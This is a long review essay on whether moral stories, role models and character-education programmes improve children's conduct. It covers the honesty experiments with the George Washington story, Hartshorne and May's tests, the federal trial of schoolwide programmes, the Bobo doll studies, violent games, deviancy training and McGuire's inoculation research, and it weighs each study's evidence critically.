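Rousseau thought a sheltered upbringing could also make a child proud. When Emile finally sees how foolishly other people live, he will be tempted to conclude that he is wise and they are fools, and to take credit for what he owes to his tutor and to luck. Rousseau would almost rather Emile shared their prejudices than felt this pride. Arguments won't cure him of it, so the tutor lets flatterers fool him and card sharps take his money, and then thanks them for the lesson.

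## Do stories and role models improve conduct?

Psychologists have tested Rousseau's worry that children take the wrong lessons from stories. They usually get a child to break a small rule and then ask the child about it, so most of their findings concern honesty rather than courage or justice.

### The toy behind the chair

The best-known experiment, reported in *Can Classic Moral Stories Promote Honesty in Children?* (Lee, Talwar and colleagues, 2014), tested 268 Canadian children aged three to seven. Each child sat facing away from a table and guessed which toy was on it from the sound it made. The first toys were easy, such as a duck that quacked. Then the experimenter put down a toy that played music from a greeting card, which gave no clue. She told the child not to turn around and left the room for a minute, supposedly to fetch a storybook. A hidden camera showed that about three quarters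 of the children peeked.

When the experimenter came back, she covered the toy and read the child one of four stories. In "Pinocchio", a puppet's nose grows whenever he lies. In "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", a shepherd boy raises so many false alarms that nobody believes him when a real wolf comes, and it eats him. In "George Washington and the Cherry Tree", George admits to his father that he cut down the tree, and his father praises him for telling the truth. The control group heard "The Tortoise and the Hare", which has nothing to do with lying. She then asked each child to tell the truth and asked whether they had peeked.

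Lee and colleagues expected all three moral stories to make children more honest, but only the one about George Washington did. *Moral Stories Can Promote Honesty in Chinese Young Children* (Sai, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that, among children who had peeked when told not to, half of those who heard the Washington story confessed, compared with around 30% of those who heard the control story about a tortoise. "Pinocchio" and "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" did no better than the control story.

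To find out why, Lee and colleagues read 60 other children a version of the George Washington story in which George lies and his father finds out, takes away his axe and says how disappointed he is. Now I Know's *The Case of George Washington versus Pinocchio* reports that only about 30% of the peekers confessed. Lee and colleagues concluded that praising honesty may work better than warning children about dishonesty. This is a reasonable reading, but they compared each version with the tortoise story and did not report a direct test between the two endings.

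The well-known version of this result slightly overstates it. McGill University, where Talwar works, announced in *Stories that motivate children to be honest* that children who heard about George were three times more likely to tell the truth. That number comes from an odds ratio of 3.13, which compares how many children confessed for each one who lied. The share of children who confessed rose from 30% to 50%, which makes a child less than twice as likely to confess. Lee and colleagues call the effect modest.

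### Trying it again elsewhere

The effect has not appeared in every study. *Deception and attitudes toward deception* (Butean, 2020) describes a close replication with 296 Romanian children aged three to six. The researchers replaced George Washington with a prince, because small children often hear stories about princes, but kept the cherry tree. About half of the children who peeked lied, and the story they had heard made no difference.

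Two experiments by the psychologist Ding Xiao Pan and others gave mixed results. In the first, stories about animals that behaved like people affected the honesty of three- and four-year-olds but not of five- and six-year-olds, according to *Tails of truth* (2025), from the National University of Singapore. Sai and colleagues attribute the older group's result to the control condition, in which unusually many children confessed.

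In the second experiment, reported in *An assessment of when moral stories promote children's honesty*, Ding, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested 383 children aged three to six. They found that positive stories promoted honesty only when an adult also encouraged the child to be like the hero. Lee's experimenter had likewise told children who heard the cherry tree story to be like George, and those who heard about Pinocchio or the shepherd boy not to be like them. The Canadian result may therefore be due as much to the instruction as to the story.

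Sai and colleagues left the instruction out and still found an effect. They used Chinese stories with 108 children aged five and six, all of whom had peeked. In the positive story, a boy called Guo Moruo confesses to picking his uncle's flowers, and his uncle praises him. Thirteen of 36 children confessed after hearing it, compared with three of 36 in the control group. The difference is large, but it amounts to ten children, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

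Liang, Wang and Zhou (2025), in *The Influence of Different Types of Moral Stories on Honest Behaviour*, found an even bigger gap among Chinese children aged seven to eleven, but their figures have two problems. First, they counted children who had never peeked and said so as honest. Any peeking happened before the story, so the story can't have caused that part of the honesty. Second, they give two different figures for the honesty of the same control group.

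A Turkish study, *Do Stories About Lying and Honesty Reduce Lie-Telling Behaviors in Children?* (Aydin, 2024), found nearly the opposite of Lee's result. Aydin told 176 children aged four and five a story before the guessing game instead of after it, and told the control group no story. Only "Pinocchio" clearly reduced lying.

The table gives the share of children whom each team counted as truthful. Butean reports no separate rates for each story.

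| Study | Children | Control group | Honesty praised | Lying punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Canada, 3–7 | about 30% | 50% | about 30% (George, new ending) |
| Sai and colleagues | China, 5–6 | 8% | 36% | 14% |
| Liang and colleagues | China, 7–11 | 43% | 79% | 60% (George, new ending) |
| Aydin | Turkey, 4–5 | 38% | 50% | 56% (Wolf), 72% (Pinocchio) |

Positive stories probably help some children to own up, but they are unreliable. Even in the successful experiments with young children, half or more of those who peeked after hearing the positive story still lied. They also had little to gain by lying beyond avoiding a scolding or winning a small prize. Other researchers tried Lee's story and instruction in a setting where lying brought the better reward. The summary on Behaviorist Book Club, a website for behaviour analysts, describes the results as mixed and the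 effect as small.

All of these researchers also asked their question within minutes of telling the story. Lee and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect lasts. Plato and Aristotle were interested in what years of stories do to a person's character, which a ten-minute experiment can't show.

### Praise and warning

A story about praise might do more than a story about punishment partly because the child in this experiment is already in trouble. Butean's team also asked children about a boy or girl who accidentally spills a glass of water on the carpet. Most thought the child would tell their mother, but three quarters expected something unpleasant to follow, usually punishment. Most of the parents thought their children would expect praise. A child who expects punishment for confessing gains little from a story about what happens to liars, because both choices look bad. The cherry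 tree story makes confessing look better, because George's father is pleased with him.

The positive stories also show the child what to do. George has broken a rule, an adult asks him about it, and he tells the truth, which is what the experimenter wants the child to do. The stories of Pinocchio and the shepherd boy show only what to avoid. In the cautionary story that Sai and colleagues used, a boy takes credit for a clever way of peeling walnuts and his father punishes him for the lie. He hasn't broken anything or disobeyed anyone, so a child who has just peeked at a toy might not see the connection. These experiments therefore compare stories that differ both in whether they show praise or punishment and in whether they contain a confession. A better test would include a cautionary story in which the liar eventually confesses.

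Timing may explain the Turkish result. A child who hears "Pinocchio" before the game can still decide not to peek, while the children in Lee's study had already peeked when they heard their story. Aydin did not report how many children peeked after each story, so the growing nose may have put them off peeking rather than lying. Aydin suggests instead that small children pay attention to consequences they can see, and that Turkish children know "Pinocchio" particularly well. If timing is the explanation, warnings would be more useful before a temptation and good examples afterwards, but a single study is weak evidence for that.

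Cautionary tales may make children slightly more honest. Children who heard one were often slightly more honest than the control group, but the groups were too small to detect a small benefit reliably. None of the researchers found that hearing about a liar made children lie more. In *Promoting Honesty* (2015), for example, researchers questioned children about an accident that somebody else had caused. When asked directly, children who had heard a positive story were more truthful than the rest, and those who had heard a cautionary story were no more or less truthful than those who had heard a neutral one.

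But in all of these cautionary stories the liar suffers for lying. Plato and Rousseau worried more about wrongdoers whom children admire, such as the fox who gets the cheese. The results suggest that a bad example is fairly harmless when it is obviously punished, but the experiments did not test stories in which the liar benefits.

### What children think the story is about

A story can also fail because the child doesn't see the point. In *Moral Theme Comprehension in Children*, Narvaez, Gleason and colleagues (1999) had third-graders, fifth-graders and university students read moral stories and identify the theme, partly by choosing which other short story shared it. The younger children were much worse at this, even after the researchers controlled for reading comprehension. So a child, like Rousseau's boy with his nasty medicine, may retell a story accurately and still not know what it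 is supposed to teach.

Mares and Acosta (2008) found something similar with television in *Be Kind to Three-Legged Dogs*. They showed kindergarteners an episode of the cartoon *Clifford the Big Red Dog* in which the other dogs are wary of a dog with three legs and then learn to accept him. The programme's makers wanted to teach children to accept people who are different, but many of the children thought the lesson was about dogs with three legs.

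The order of events may add to the problem, because children's programmes often spend most of an episode on a quarrel and resolve it only at the end. In *Media Exposure, Aggression and Prosocial Behavior During Early Childhood*, Ostrov, Gentile and Crick (2006) followed preschool children and found that those who watched more educational programmes showed more relational aggression, which means hurting others by leaving them out or threatening to end a friendship. One explanation is that small children learn from the long quarrel and don't connect it with the reconciliation. But the researchers didn't decide who watched what, so other differences between the families may explain the result.

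Plato's doubts about explaining bad stories to very young children seem justified if four-year-olds can't reliably connect a deed in a cartoon with a judgment of it later in the same cartoon.

Rousseau went further and doubted that an explanation helps anyone who has missed the point. Ding and colleagues' experiment counts against this. The story alone didn't make the children more honest, but some became more honest once an adult told them to be like the hero. This is a very simple explanation, and the children may just have been obeying the adult. Still, it seems an adult can supply part of what a small child misses. There are limits, though, and Sai and colleagues left three-year-olds out of their study because many of them didn't understand the stories at all.

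Understanding isn't enough either, because children can learn a standard without acquiring the disposition to follow it. In Butean's study, 86% of the children said that the child who spilled the water would confess. Yet about half of the peekers lied themselves, and a child's answer about the spilled water was unrelated to whether that child lied. In *Promoting Honesty*, the children who lied understood truth and lies better than those who didn't lie, probably because lying takes some understanding.

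Adults do not always set a good example. Butean asked 59 Romanian parents about lies they tell their children, and 78% said they had told a child that lying would make the child's nose grow like Pinocchio's.

### Classmates and heroes

A live example might have more influence than a character in a book. *The Impact of Peer Observational Learning on Honesty Following a Transgression* (Sliman and Noell, 2025) describes a 2018 study by Ma and colleagues in which five- and six-year-olds watched a classmate admit to peeking. The children who watched were no more honest than usual when nothing happened to the classmate, but many more of them confessed when an adult praised the classmate, as Bandura would have expected.

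Sliman and Noell tried the same idea with a video. Children in Virginia watched a clip of less than 30 seconds in which an adult praises a child for admitting to cheating at tic-tac-toe. Among the children who peeked at a toy, eight of the 27 who saw this clip confessed, compared with seven of the 24 who saw a neutral clip. With so few children, the study could have missed a real effect. The researchers also suspect that the clip was too subtle, and that children didn't see what cheating at tic-tac-toe had to do with peeking.

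Children also respond to what they hear about other children in general. *Messaging about descriptive and injunctive norms can promote honesty in young children* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) reports on a study of 568 Chinese children aged three to six. Some heard that most children confess after cheating, and others heard that most children approve of confessing. Both messages made them more likely to confess, even though neither included a story or a person to admire. A child who lives among liars would get the opposite message from experience, a danger Bandura had in mind when he wrote about the people we associate with.

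*Attainable and Relevant Moral Exemplars Are More Effective than Extraordinary Exemplars* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments on which role models work best with older students. In the first, undergraduates did more voluntary work after reading about volunteers whose efforts they could match than after reading about volunteers whose efforts they couldn't. The second took place in middle-school moral education classes, where examples from among the pupils' peers led to more voluntary work than historical figures did. It compared existing classes, so the pupils may already have differed. But both experiments tracked what students did over weeks, far longer than the few minutes in most of the honesty studies.

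The results support Aristotle's account of emulation and Kant's suspicion of stories about extraordinary merit, at least for voluntary work. A school that wants pupils to help at a food bank would do better to talk about a girl in the year above who goes on Saturdays than about Mother Teresa.

But an example close to home can also annoy people. In *The Rejection of Moral Rebels*, Monin, Sawyer and Marquez (2008) found that adults can feel something like the resentment Kant expected from naughty pupils. In one experiment, some participants played detective in a burglary case where the evidence pointed to the only black suspect. All of them then learned about somebody who had refused to do the task because it seemed racist. Participants who had not done the task admired the refusal, but those who had done it liked the person less, apparently because the refusal made them look bad. The resentment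 faded if they had first written about something they valued in themselves.

This may be another reason why the cherry tree story works when it does. The child who hears it has just broken a rule by peeking. George has broken a rule too, and the only thing he does that the child hasn't yet done is admit it.

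## What have character-education programmes achieved?

Schools have years to attempt what these storytellers tried in ten minutes. Many have used that time for character education programmes, which aim to develop moral qualities such as honesty and self-control. In the 1920s, researchers first investigated on a large scale whether such teaching makes children behave better.

### Hartshorne and May's tests

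The Character Education Inquiry, an American research project, began by studying children's moral knowledge. In *Testing the Knowledge of Right and Wrong* (1926–27), Hartshorne and May asked where children got their moral ideas and whether children who knew more about right and wrong also behaved better. The children's ideas resembled those of their parents and friends much more than those of their teachers.

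The two researchers then tested conduct, and published the results in three volumes between 1928 and 1930. They gave about 11,000 children, aged 8 to 16, chances to cheat, lie and steal when it seemed nobody would find out. In one test, they secretly recorded a class's answers, then handed the papers back and let the children mark their own, so any changed answer was evidence of cheating. In another, children had to write in small circles with their eyes shut. Almost nobody can do this, so a high score meant the child had peeked. To test stealing, the researchers gave each child a box of puzzles with a coin in it, and checked which boxes came back without the coin. They also asked children whether they had cheated, and caught some lying.

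How honestly a child behaved in one test was a poor guide to how honestly they behaved in another. A girl who cheated by changing her spelling answers might well not steal the coin from the box. The correlation between two tests was typically only about 0.2, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match.

Moral instruction seemed to make little difference. Children in clubs that set out to teach honesty cheated about as often as other children, and Hartshorne and May concluded that urging children to be honest does not necessarily affect what they do. Families decided which clubs their children joined, so this comparison was not an experiment.

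Some of the inconsistency came from the tests themselves. One chance to steal a coin is a poor measure of a child's honesty, but random errors partly cancel out when researchers combine several tests. If single tests correlate at *r* on average, two sets of *k* such tests should correlate at *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With *r* = 0.2 and nine tests in each set, the result is about 0.69. Roger Burton reanalysed the original results in *Generality of honesty reconsidered* (1963) and found a modest general tendency towards honesty or dishonesty, although the situation still mattered a great deal.

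A parent who has known a child for years may be right to call the child honest and still be wrong about what she will do this afternoon. Philosophers have argued about what this means for virtue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* explains that the sceptics Gilbert Harman and John Doris accept "local" traits, which people show in narrow kinds of situation. They doubt that most people have virtues that carry over from one kind of situation to another, the sort a school hopes to instil when it teaches honesty in a weekly lesson.

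### Retreat and return

By the middle of the century, direct teaching of character had lost favour in American schools, partly because of the Inquiry and partly because families of many faiths did not want their children taught somebody else's morality. In the 1960s and 1970s, many teachers turned to values clarification, which helped pupils work out their own values without telling them which to hold. Others used Kohlberg's discussions of moral dilemmas.

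Character teaching returned in the 1980s and 1990s, with support from educators such as Thomas Lickona and politicians such as William Bennett, a former US education secretary. Bennett's bestselling anthology *The Book of Virtues* (1993) closely resembles the collection Plato's education official was supposed to compile.

In Britain, the University of Birmingham opened the Jubilee Centre for Character and Virtues in 2012. Its approach comes from Aristotle, and it aims to develop pupils' practical wisdom rather than mere obedience. The centre holds that pupils pick up character from the adults around them and learn about it in lessons, and that they should eventually seek it for themselves.

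### Seven programmes in 84 schools

In 2004 the US government began a large trial of seven schoolwide programmes. Researchers randomly assigned 84 schools in six states to adopt a programme or carry on as before. They followed more than 6,000 pupils from the start of third grade, at about age eight, to the end of fifth grade. They used 20 measures of social and emotional competence, behaviour, schoolwork and school atmosphere (Sparks, 2010, *Character Education Found to Fall Short in Federal Study*).

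The seven programmes evaluated in *Efficacy of Schoolwide Programs to Promote Social and Character Development* (Ruby and Doolittle, 2010) made no detectable difference overall. Of 60 estimates for the programmes combined, 2 were statistically significant. At the usual threshold, about 3 would be significant by chance if the programmes did nothing. When the programmes were assessed individually, 16 of 420 estimates were significant, compared with about 21 expected by chance, and 7 of those 16 effects were harmful. Significant results were more common than expected by chance when the researchers divided pupils by their initial level of risk (41 of 270), but the report still found no evidence that the programmes improved outcomes for any particular group.

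One of the seven, Love in a Big World, resembled the "bag of virtues" that Kohlberg complained about. For 30 weeks a year, teachers led reading, writing and discussion about traits such as honesty and responsibility. Pupils became more altruistic in the first year, according to Sparks. By the third year this benefit had disappeared, and pupils in the programme felt less safe and less engaged with learning than pupils elsewhere.

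The other schools were teaching character too, so the trial compared more character education with less. In any one year, between 20% and 36% of teachers in the other schools reported using an activity related to a character goal, compared with about 70% in the programme schools. This overlap could hide a small benefit, though a large one should still have appeared.

Poor delivery is a less convincing explanation, because schools that followed their programme closely did no better than schools that didn't. The programmes also failed to change how teachers behaved, such as whether they modelled politeness or involved pupils in decisions. If pupils learn mainly from the adults in front of them, as Bandura's work suggests, the programmes added lessons about good conduct without improving the examples pupils learn from most.

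Supporters of the programmes had other objections. Mark Greenberg, who studied one of them, pointed out that if 80% of pupils have no behaviour problems to begin with, an improvement among the rest is hard to see. Allen Ruby replied that the local research teams had agreed to the design in advance and had expected the programmes to help everyone.

### Positive Action

Another of the seven programmes, Positive Action, has had much better results elsewhere. It gives children about 140 scripted lessons a year, each around 15 minutes long, on topics from sleep and nutrition to admitting mistakes. Its central idea is that good actions make people feel good about themselves, which leads to better thoughts and more good actions. Schools also hold assemblies, put up posters and hand out stickers and tokens for good behaviour.

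Beets, Flay and colleagues, in *Use of a Social and Character Development Program to Prevent Substance Use*, report a randomised trial in 20 Hawaiian schools. In the schools that ran the programme, 10% of fifth-graders said they had ever drunk alcohol, compared with 19% in the other schools. About 2% said they had carried a knife or razor to hurt someone, compared with 6% in the other schools.

These differences are large, but they come from what ten-year-olds wrote about themselves. Nearly 11% of the children in the comparison schools said they had carried a gun, and 5% said they had shot at someone, so some of them may have been joking or thinking of toys. Teachers also reported less fighting in the programme schools, where they said 23% of pupils got into a lot of fights, compared with 33% in the comparison schools. But the teachers in the programme schools had delivered the lessons and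 knew what the programme was for. Beets and colleagues also used one-tailed statistical tests, which can detect only a benefit. They argued that they didn't need to distinguish a harmful programme from a useless one, because schools should reject both.

School records provide better evidence because they don't depend on what pupils say. Blueprints' *Positive Action*, an entry in an American registry of prevention programmes, reports that the Hawaiian programme schools had lower absenteeism and better reading and maths scores after three years. Suspensions were also lower a year later, while the schools were still using the programme. But a school that has just adopted a positive approach to discipline may suspend fewer pupils for the same behaviour.

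The Chicago results are harder to interpret, because two teams analysed the same trial and disagreed. The government's contractor found no significant effects in the 14 Chicago schools that took part in the federal study. A team led by Brian Flay, who is married to the programme's founder, Carol Allred, reported that after three years pupils in the programme schools showed 31% less substance use, 36% less violence and 41% less bullying. Flay attributes the disagreement to the contractor's choice of outcomes and to a statistical model that did not suit those outcomes. He also says that 14 schools were too few to detect an effect reliably. He may be right about the model, since most children report no violence and the scores cluster at zero. But if the result depends this much on the analysis, it needs support from people with no stake in the programme.

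That support has been weak. A trial in 24 schools in Belize found one significant benefit among about 15 outcomes, although teachers could adapt the lessons and the trial lasted only a year. An independent, non-randomised evaluation in North Carolina found better self-esteem but no reduction in aggression, and the programme may have slightly worsened anxiety and depression.

*Integration of academic and health education for the prevention of physical aggression*, a review of school programmes, suggests that the consistent results in Hawaii and Chicago may reflect the developer's involvement, which often helps schools deliver a programme properly. But delivery in Chicago was mediocre. According to Blueprints, none of the seven programme schools had got beyond a "moderate to high" level after three years. Another possible explanation is that people who believe in a programme make choices that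 favour it, without being dishonest.

Even if Positive Action works, the trials don't show why. A pupil in one of these schools gets lessons, puppets, role play, rewards and a head teacher who often talks about kindness. Aristotle might credit any improvement to the practice, and Locke to the rewards. To find out what the good examples contribute, researchers would have to give some schools the whole programme and others the same programme without the examples.

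### Knights and Narnia

Programmes built around literature come closer to isolating the effect of exemplars. In the Jubilee Centre's Knightly Virtues programme, pupils aged 9 to 11 read stories such as *Don Quixote*, *El Cid* and *The Merchant of Venice* and wrote in journals about the virtues in them. Compared with a control group, they became better at applying the language of virtue to their own lives. The centre calls this "virtue literacy".

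Narnian Virtues, which Mark Pike of the University of Leeds developed with Lickona, uses C. S. Lewis's novels in English lessons for pupils of about 11 to 14. The stories include bad behaviour as well as good. In *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, Edmund betrays his brother and sisters to a witch who has given him Turkish delight, and later regrets it. A teacher can ask why he did it and when he could have stopped, much as Plutarch questioned Achilles' conduct with his pupils. Evaluations of the programme have shown clearer gains in pupils' understanding of virtue than in their behaviour.

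Virtue literacy is worth having, because a boy who can't tell courage from recklessness will find it hard to aim for courage. But Hartshorne and May found that children's moral knowledge was only weakly related to their conduct.

### The average effect

Combining many studies gives more positive results than the federal trial does. *A comprehensive meta-analysis of character education programs* (Brown, McGrath and colleagues, 2023) pooled 214 studies of about 307,000 people, all published by 2017. The average effect was 0.24 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.28), so a typical pupil in a programme scored higher than about 59% of pupils without one. Members of the same team had earlier found an average effect of 0.33 across 64 studies.

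The What Works Clearinghouse's *Character Education* (2007), a US government review, treated an average effect of 0.25 or more as substantively important, so 0.24 is just below that threshold. The true figure is probably lower, because Brown and colleagues found signs that studies with good results were more likely to be published. When they corrected for this, the average fell but stayed above zero. Kohlberg's dilemma discussions were one of the three programmes with above-average effects in several studies, which is some evidence for teaching reasons rather than lists of traits.

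An average of this kind also mixes strong studies with weak ones. Every included study had a control group, but that doesn't guarantee that the pupils were comparable to begin with. In an early study of Positive Action, for example, researchers matched 20 schools already using the programme with 40 that had not used it. The programme schools had better test scores and less violence. But a school that adopts a programme and keeps it going for years may have an unusually energetic head teacher, who would have improved the school anyway. Random assignment deals with this problem, and the largest randomised trial found no effect.

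A programme's apparent success also depends on what the study measures. The What Works Clearinghouse rated behaviour separately from "knowledge, attitudes, and values", because a programme can improve one without the other. Studies often rely on pupils' own reports of their behaviour. In Chicago, one questionnaire asked pupils whether they apologised when they had done something wrong. After three years of lessons about apologising, a child knows which answer adults want, whether or not he apologises.

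Another Chicago measure shows how hard such answers are to interpret. Researchers asked pupils about 51 kinds of good behaviour and counted how many they said they did "all of the time". Over the study, the average score fell from 68% of the maximum to 40% in the comparison schools, and from 64% to 44% in the programme schools. Flay's team concluded that Positive Action had slowed a decline in good behaviour. But the scores may have fallen because children admit more of their faults as they get older, in which case the programme may have made pupils slower to admit theirs.

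### From lessons to new situations

Some evidence suggests that the programmes' lessons carry over into pupils' behaviour. Positive Action teaches self-control and honesty, and the Hawaiian schools that used it recorded better attendance, higher test scores and fewer suspensions. These improvements go beyond learning the right answers to questions about virtue. But they took place in the same schools that taught the lessons, displayed the posters and gave out the rewards, so they don't show how the pupils would behave somewhere that did none of this.

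The evidence is weaker still for exemplars alone. Lessons based on stories can teach pupils to recognise and discuss virtues, but researchers have not shown that reading about an honest knight makes a child more honest in situations the lessons didn't cover. The low correlations that Hartshorne and May found are a reason to expect little carry-over. A school that wants pupils to be honest in both exams and football probably has to work on each.

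Most modern trials are poor at detecting such carry-over because they rely on questionnaires and on reports from people who know about the programme. The tests of the 1920s were better because they gave a child a real chance to take a coin, and the child didn't know that anyone was checking.

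## Do bad examples harm people, and does controlled exposure protect them?

Character programmes mostly give pupils good examples, so we can't learn from their results what bad ones do. Plato thought bad examples corrupt the young, while Milton thought people who have never faced vice haven't shown virtue. Both could be partly right, just as a virus can make people ill in one form and protect them in another. Psychologists have tested the two ideas separately, usually with different people and very different bad examples.

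### An attack on a doll

Bandura, Ross and Ross (1961) ran the best-known experiment on whether bad examples cause harm, with 72 children aged three to five at Stanford University's nursery school. In two of the three groups, each child sat in a corner making pictures while an adult played in the opposite corner. In one of these groups, the adult quietly assembled construction toys for ten minutes. In the other, the adult stopped assembling them after a minute and attacked a five-foot inflatable doll called Bobo, sitting on it, punching it in the nose, hitting it with a mallet and kicking it around the room while saying things like "Sock him in the nose". The third group saw no adult.

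The experimenter then frustrated all the children by letting them play with a fire engine and other attractive toys for about two minutes before taking the toys away. She brought each child to another room with a smaller Bobo doll, a mallet, dart guns, crayons and a tea set, and observers watched the child through a one-way mirror for 20 minutes.

Children who had seen the attack copied much of it, including the words. Children in the other groups hardly ever did these things. About a third of those who had seen the attack also repeated the adult's harmless remarks, such as "He sure is a tough fella".

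There is less evidence that the attack made the children more aggressive in general. They didn't play with the dart guns more aggressively than other children. They used the mallet on other toys more often than children who had seen no adult (20 times on average, compared with 13), but the difference could be due to chance. An inflatable doll that bounces back up is also fun to hit, so a child who hits one may simply have learned a new game.

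The calm adults also had an effect. Girls who had watched a calm adult used the mallet aggressively 0.5 times on average, compared with 13 times for girls who had seen no adult. Most of the calming effect came from the man, while children who had watched the calm woman behaved much like those who had seen no adult. Bandura and colleagues warn that comparisons between such small groups can show differences by chance.

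In 1965, Bandura showed children a film of an adult attacking the doll, with different endings. Children who saw the adult punished copied less. He then offered snacks and stickers for each act the children could reproduce, and a Macmillan psychology textbook reports that virtually all of them could reproduce the acts, whichever ending they had seen. *Albert Bandura*, a summary from the University of Texas at El Paso, likewise says that the children who saw the punishment had learned as many aggressive acts as the others. Seeing the punishment had made them less willing to attack the doll, but they still knew how. A cautionary tale may therefore teach a child how to do something wrong, and the child may use that knowledge later if doing so is rewarded.

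Small children don't copy everything, though. In *Enactment of Third-Party Punishment by 4-Year-Olds*, researchers used dolls to act out a story in which the victim of a bad act was punished instead of the culprit. When the children retold the story, some punished the victim too, but more often they punished the culprit. These four-year-olds already had a standard of their own and corrected the story to fit it, contrary to Plato's view that a young child takes whatever stamp anyone presses on it.

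### Violent games

In the cautionary stories used in the honesty experiments, the liar was always punished. Violent video games are more like Rousseau's fable of the fox, because the player often wins by hurting people.

Researchers who think violent video games do harm rely on three kinds of evidence, summarised in *The contagious impact of playing violent video games on aggression*. People who play violent games more tend to be more aggressive. Habitual play predicts later aggression, even after accounting for players' initial aggression. In experiments, people who have just played a violent game behave more aggressively. According to *Why do habitual violent video game players believe in the cathartic effects*, the most comprehensive meta-analysis concluded that violent games are a causal risk factor for aggression. Both papers say the typical effect is "not large".

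The critics' estimate is also small. Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020) pooled 28 samples, totalling about 21,000 young people followed over time. The average correlation between playing aggressive games and later aggression was 0.059, so differences in play account for about a third of one per cent of the variation in aggression. Some of this correlation may arise because aggressive children choose violent games.

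The two sides disagree more about whether such a small effect is real and whether it matters. Kühn, Kugler and colleagues (2018), in *Does playing violent video games cause aggression?*, suspected that most of the short-term results came from priming, in which a game briefly leaves violent ideas in the player's mind. So they gave people a large set of tests before and after a long period of violent gaming. Other researchers list the study among those that found no significant effect.

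None of this supports a large effect of violent games on ordinary players. If the small effect is real, Plato was right that fiction can influence people who know it is fiction, but it doesn't seem to corrupt many of them.

### Troubled teenagers in groups

Friends may be more dangerous than fictional characters because they can respond to what a person does. In *When interventions harm* (1999), Thomas Dishion, Joan McCord and François Poulin argued that programmes for troubled teenagers can make their behaviour worse by bringing them together. They called the process "deviancy training". For example, a boy tells a story about stealing a car, the others laugh, and he learns that such stories make him popular.

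Their evidence came from two experiments, described in the American Psychological Association's *Group interventions for troubled adolescents* (1999). The first involved 119 high-risk teenagers and their families. Some attended teenage groups, parent groups or both for 12 weeks, while others received only videos and written material. Smoking and teachers' reports of delinquency rose among those in the teenage groups, and both were still higher three years later. Poulin, Dishion and Burraston found that teenagers with little delinquency at the start were especially affected, as Plato would have expected of decent young people put in bad company.

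The second experiment, the Cambridge–Somerville Youth Study, began in 1939. Researchers matched 253 pairs of boys and gave one boy in each pair tutoring, medical care and a mentor until about age 16. Decades later, the men who had received the most attention over the longest time were the most likely to have died before 35, committed a serious crime, or become alcoholic or mentally ill. Boys who had gone to summer camp more than once had the worst outcomes.

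Weiss, Caron and colleagues, in *Iatrogenic Effects of Group Treatment for Antisocial Youth* (2005), re-examined both studies and were not persuaded by the evidence of harm. In the first, breath tests for smoking pointed in the same direction as the teenagers' own reports, but the difference wasn't significant. In the second, the boys had spent little time in groups, and the counsellors who chose which of them went to camp may have sent those already doing badly. The harm also appeared only about 30 years after the programme ended, although any harm from camp friendships had already had years to develop by the time of an earlier follow-up.

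Weiss and colleagues then analysed 66 studies of treatment for behaviour problems. Treatments that used groups did about as well as the rest, with average benefits of 0.79 and 0.68 standard deviations, whereas they should have done worse if groups were harmful. Of 18 new tests, 17 did not support the idea that group treatment does harm.

This is good evidence that group treatment isn't harmful in general, but most of these groups followed a structured programme with an adult in charge. *Substance Use Outcomes from Two Formats of a Cognitive-Behavioral Intervention for Aggressive Children* reports that, in the first of the two original experiments, the teenagers' smoking and delinquency grew more where deviancy training had happened in the unstructured moments between activities. Weiss and colleagues also accept that friends train each other in bad behaviour outside treatment, but they think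 a weekly meeting adds little to the hours teenagers already spend together.

### Inoculating a belief

Milton's side of the argument also has some experimental support. In the early 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire compared an unchallenged belief to a person raised in a germ-free environment, who seems healthy but has no resistance to disease. He thought people could build resistance by encountering a weakened argument against their belief along with its refutation, and he called this inoculation. AI researchers have since borrowed the word for a way of training language models.

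McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, tested 168 students in Illinois. He needed beliefs that nobody had ever challenged, so he chose truisms about health, such as the idea that everyone should see a doctor at least once a year. He told the students they were testing a measure of analytical thinking and had them underline the main point in each paragraph of several short messages.

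Students in the inoculation condition first read a message saying that yearly check-ups were obviously a good idea but that people sometimes made misguided objections to them. The message named two objections, for example that check-ups would swamp medical services and interfere with specialisation among doctors, and refuted each in detail. The students then read an attack on yearly check-ups. Some attacks developed the same two objections at full strength, while others used new ones, such as that check-ups turn people into hypochondriacs. Other students first read only arguments in favour of check-ups, or read both those arguments and the refutations.

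The table shows how strongly students held their beliefs afterwards, on a scale from 1 to 15, when the defence came before the attack.

| Defence | No attack | Attack with refuted objections | Attack with new objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.44 | – | 9.94 |
| Supporting arguments | 13.48 | – | 10.54 |
| Refutation | 11.30 | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both | 12.62 | 11.51 | 11.25 |

Students who read only supporting arguments seemed to hold the belief most strongly until someone attacked it. A parent who tells a child only why honesty is good might be similarly misled about how well the child's belief will hold up. Reading refutations of specific objections protected students almost completely against those objections, but not against new ones. Students who read both supporting arguments and refutations did better against new objections. McGuire had predicted this because he thought the refutations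 would show students that their belief was open to attack, and so make them take the supporting arguments seriously.

A defence worked about as well after the attack as before it, although he had also expected the timing to matter. This is mildly encouraging for a parent whose child has already heard the bad argument, though the whole experiment took place within two hours.

McGuire's basic result has held up. In *Sixty Years Later*, Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023) repeated his first inoculation experiment with 679 students in the Netherlands, using truisms about antibiotics and education. Inoculation protected students better than supporting arguments or no defence when the attack came two to seven days later. The experiment doesn't show how quickly the protection fades after a week. *Inoculation works and health advocacy backfires* describes an earlier meta-analysis that reached the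 same conclusion. The meta-analysis also found that refuting one objection protected people equally well against other objections, contrary to McGuire's result for refutation alone.

### Better judgement or more suspicion

Researchers now use inoculation mainly against misinformation, for example by teaching people to recognise manipulative emotional language. But someone who learns to call everything false will catch every lie without becoming a better judge of what is true. Plato's ex-criminal made this mistake when he distrusted honest people as well as crooks.

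To tell the difference, researchers have to show people true statements as well as false ones. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (2023) pooled 42 studies and found that inoculated people believed misinformation less (by 0.36 standard deviations) and true information slightly more (by 0.20). On average, inoculation seems to improve judgement, but it didn't significantly reduce people's willingness to share misinformation.

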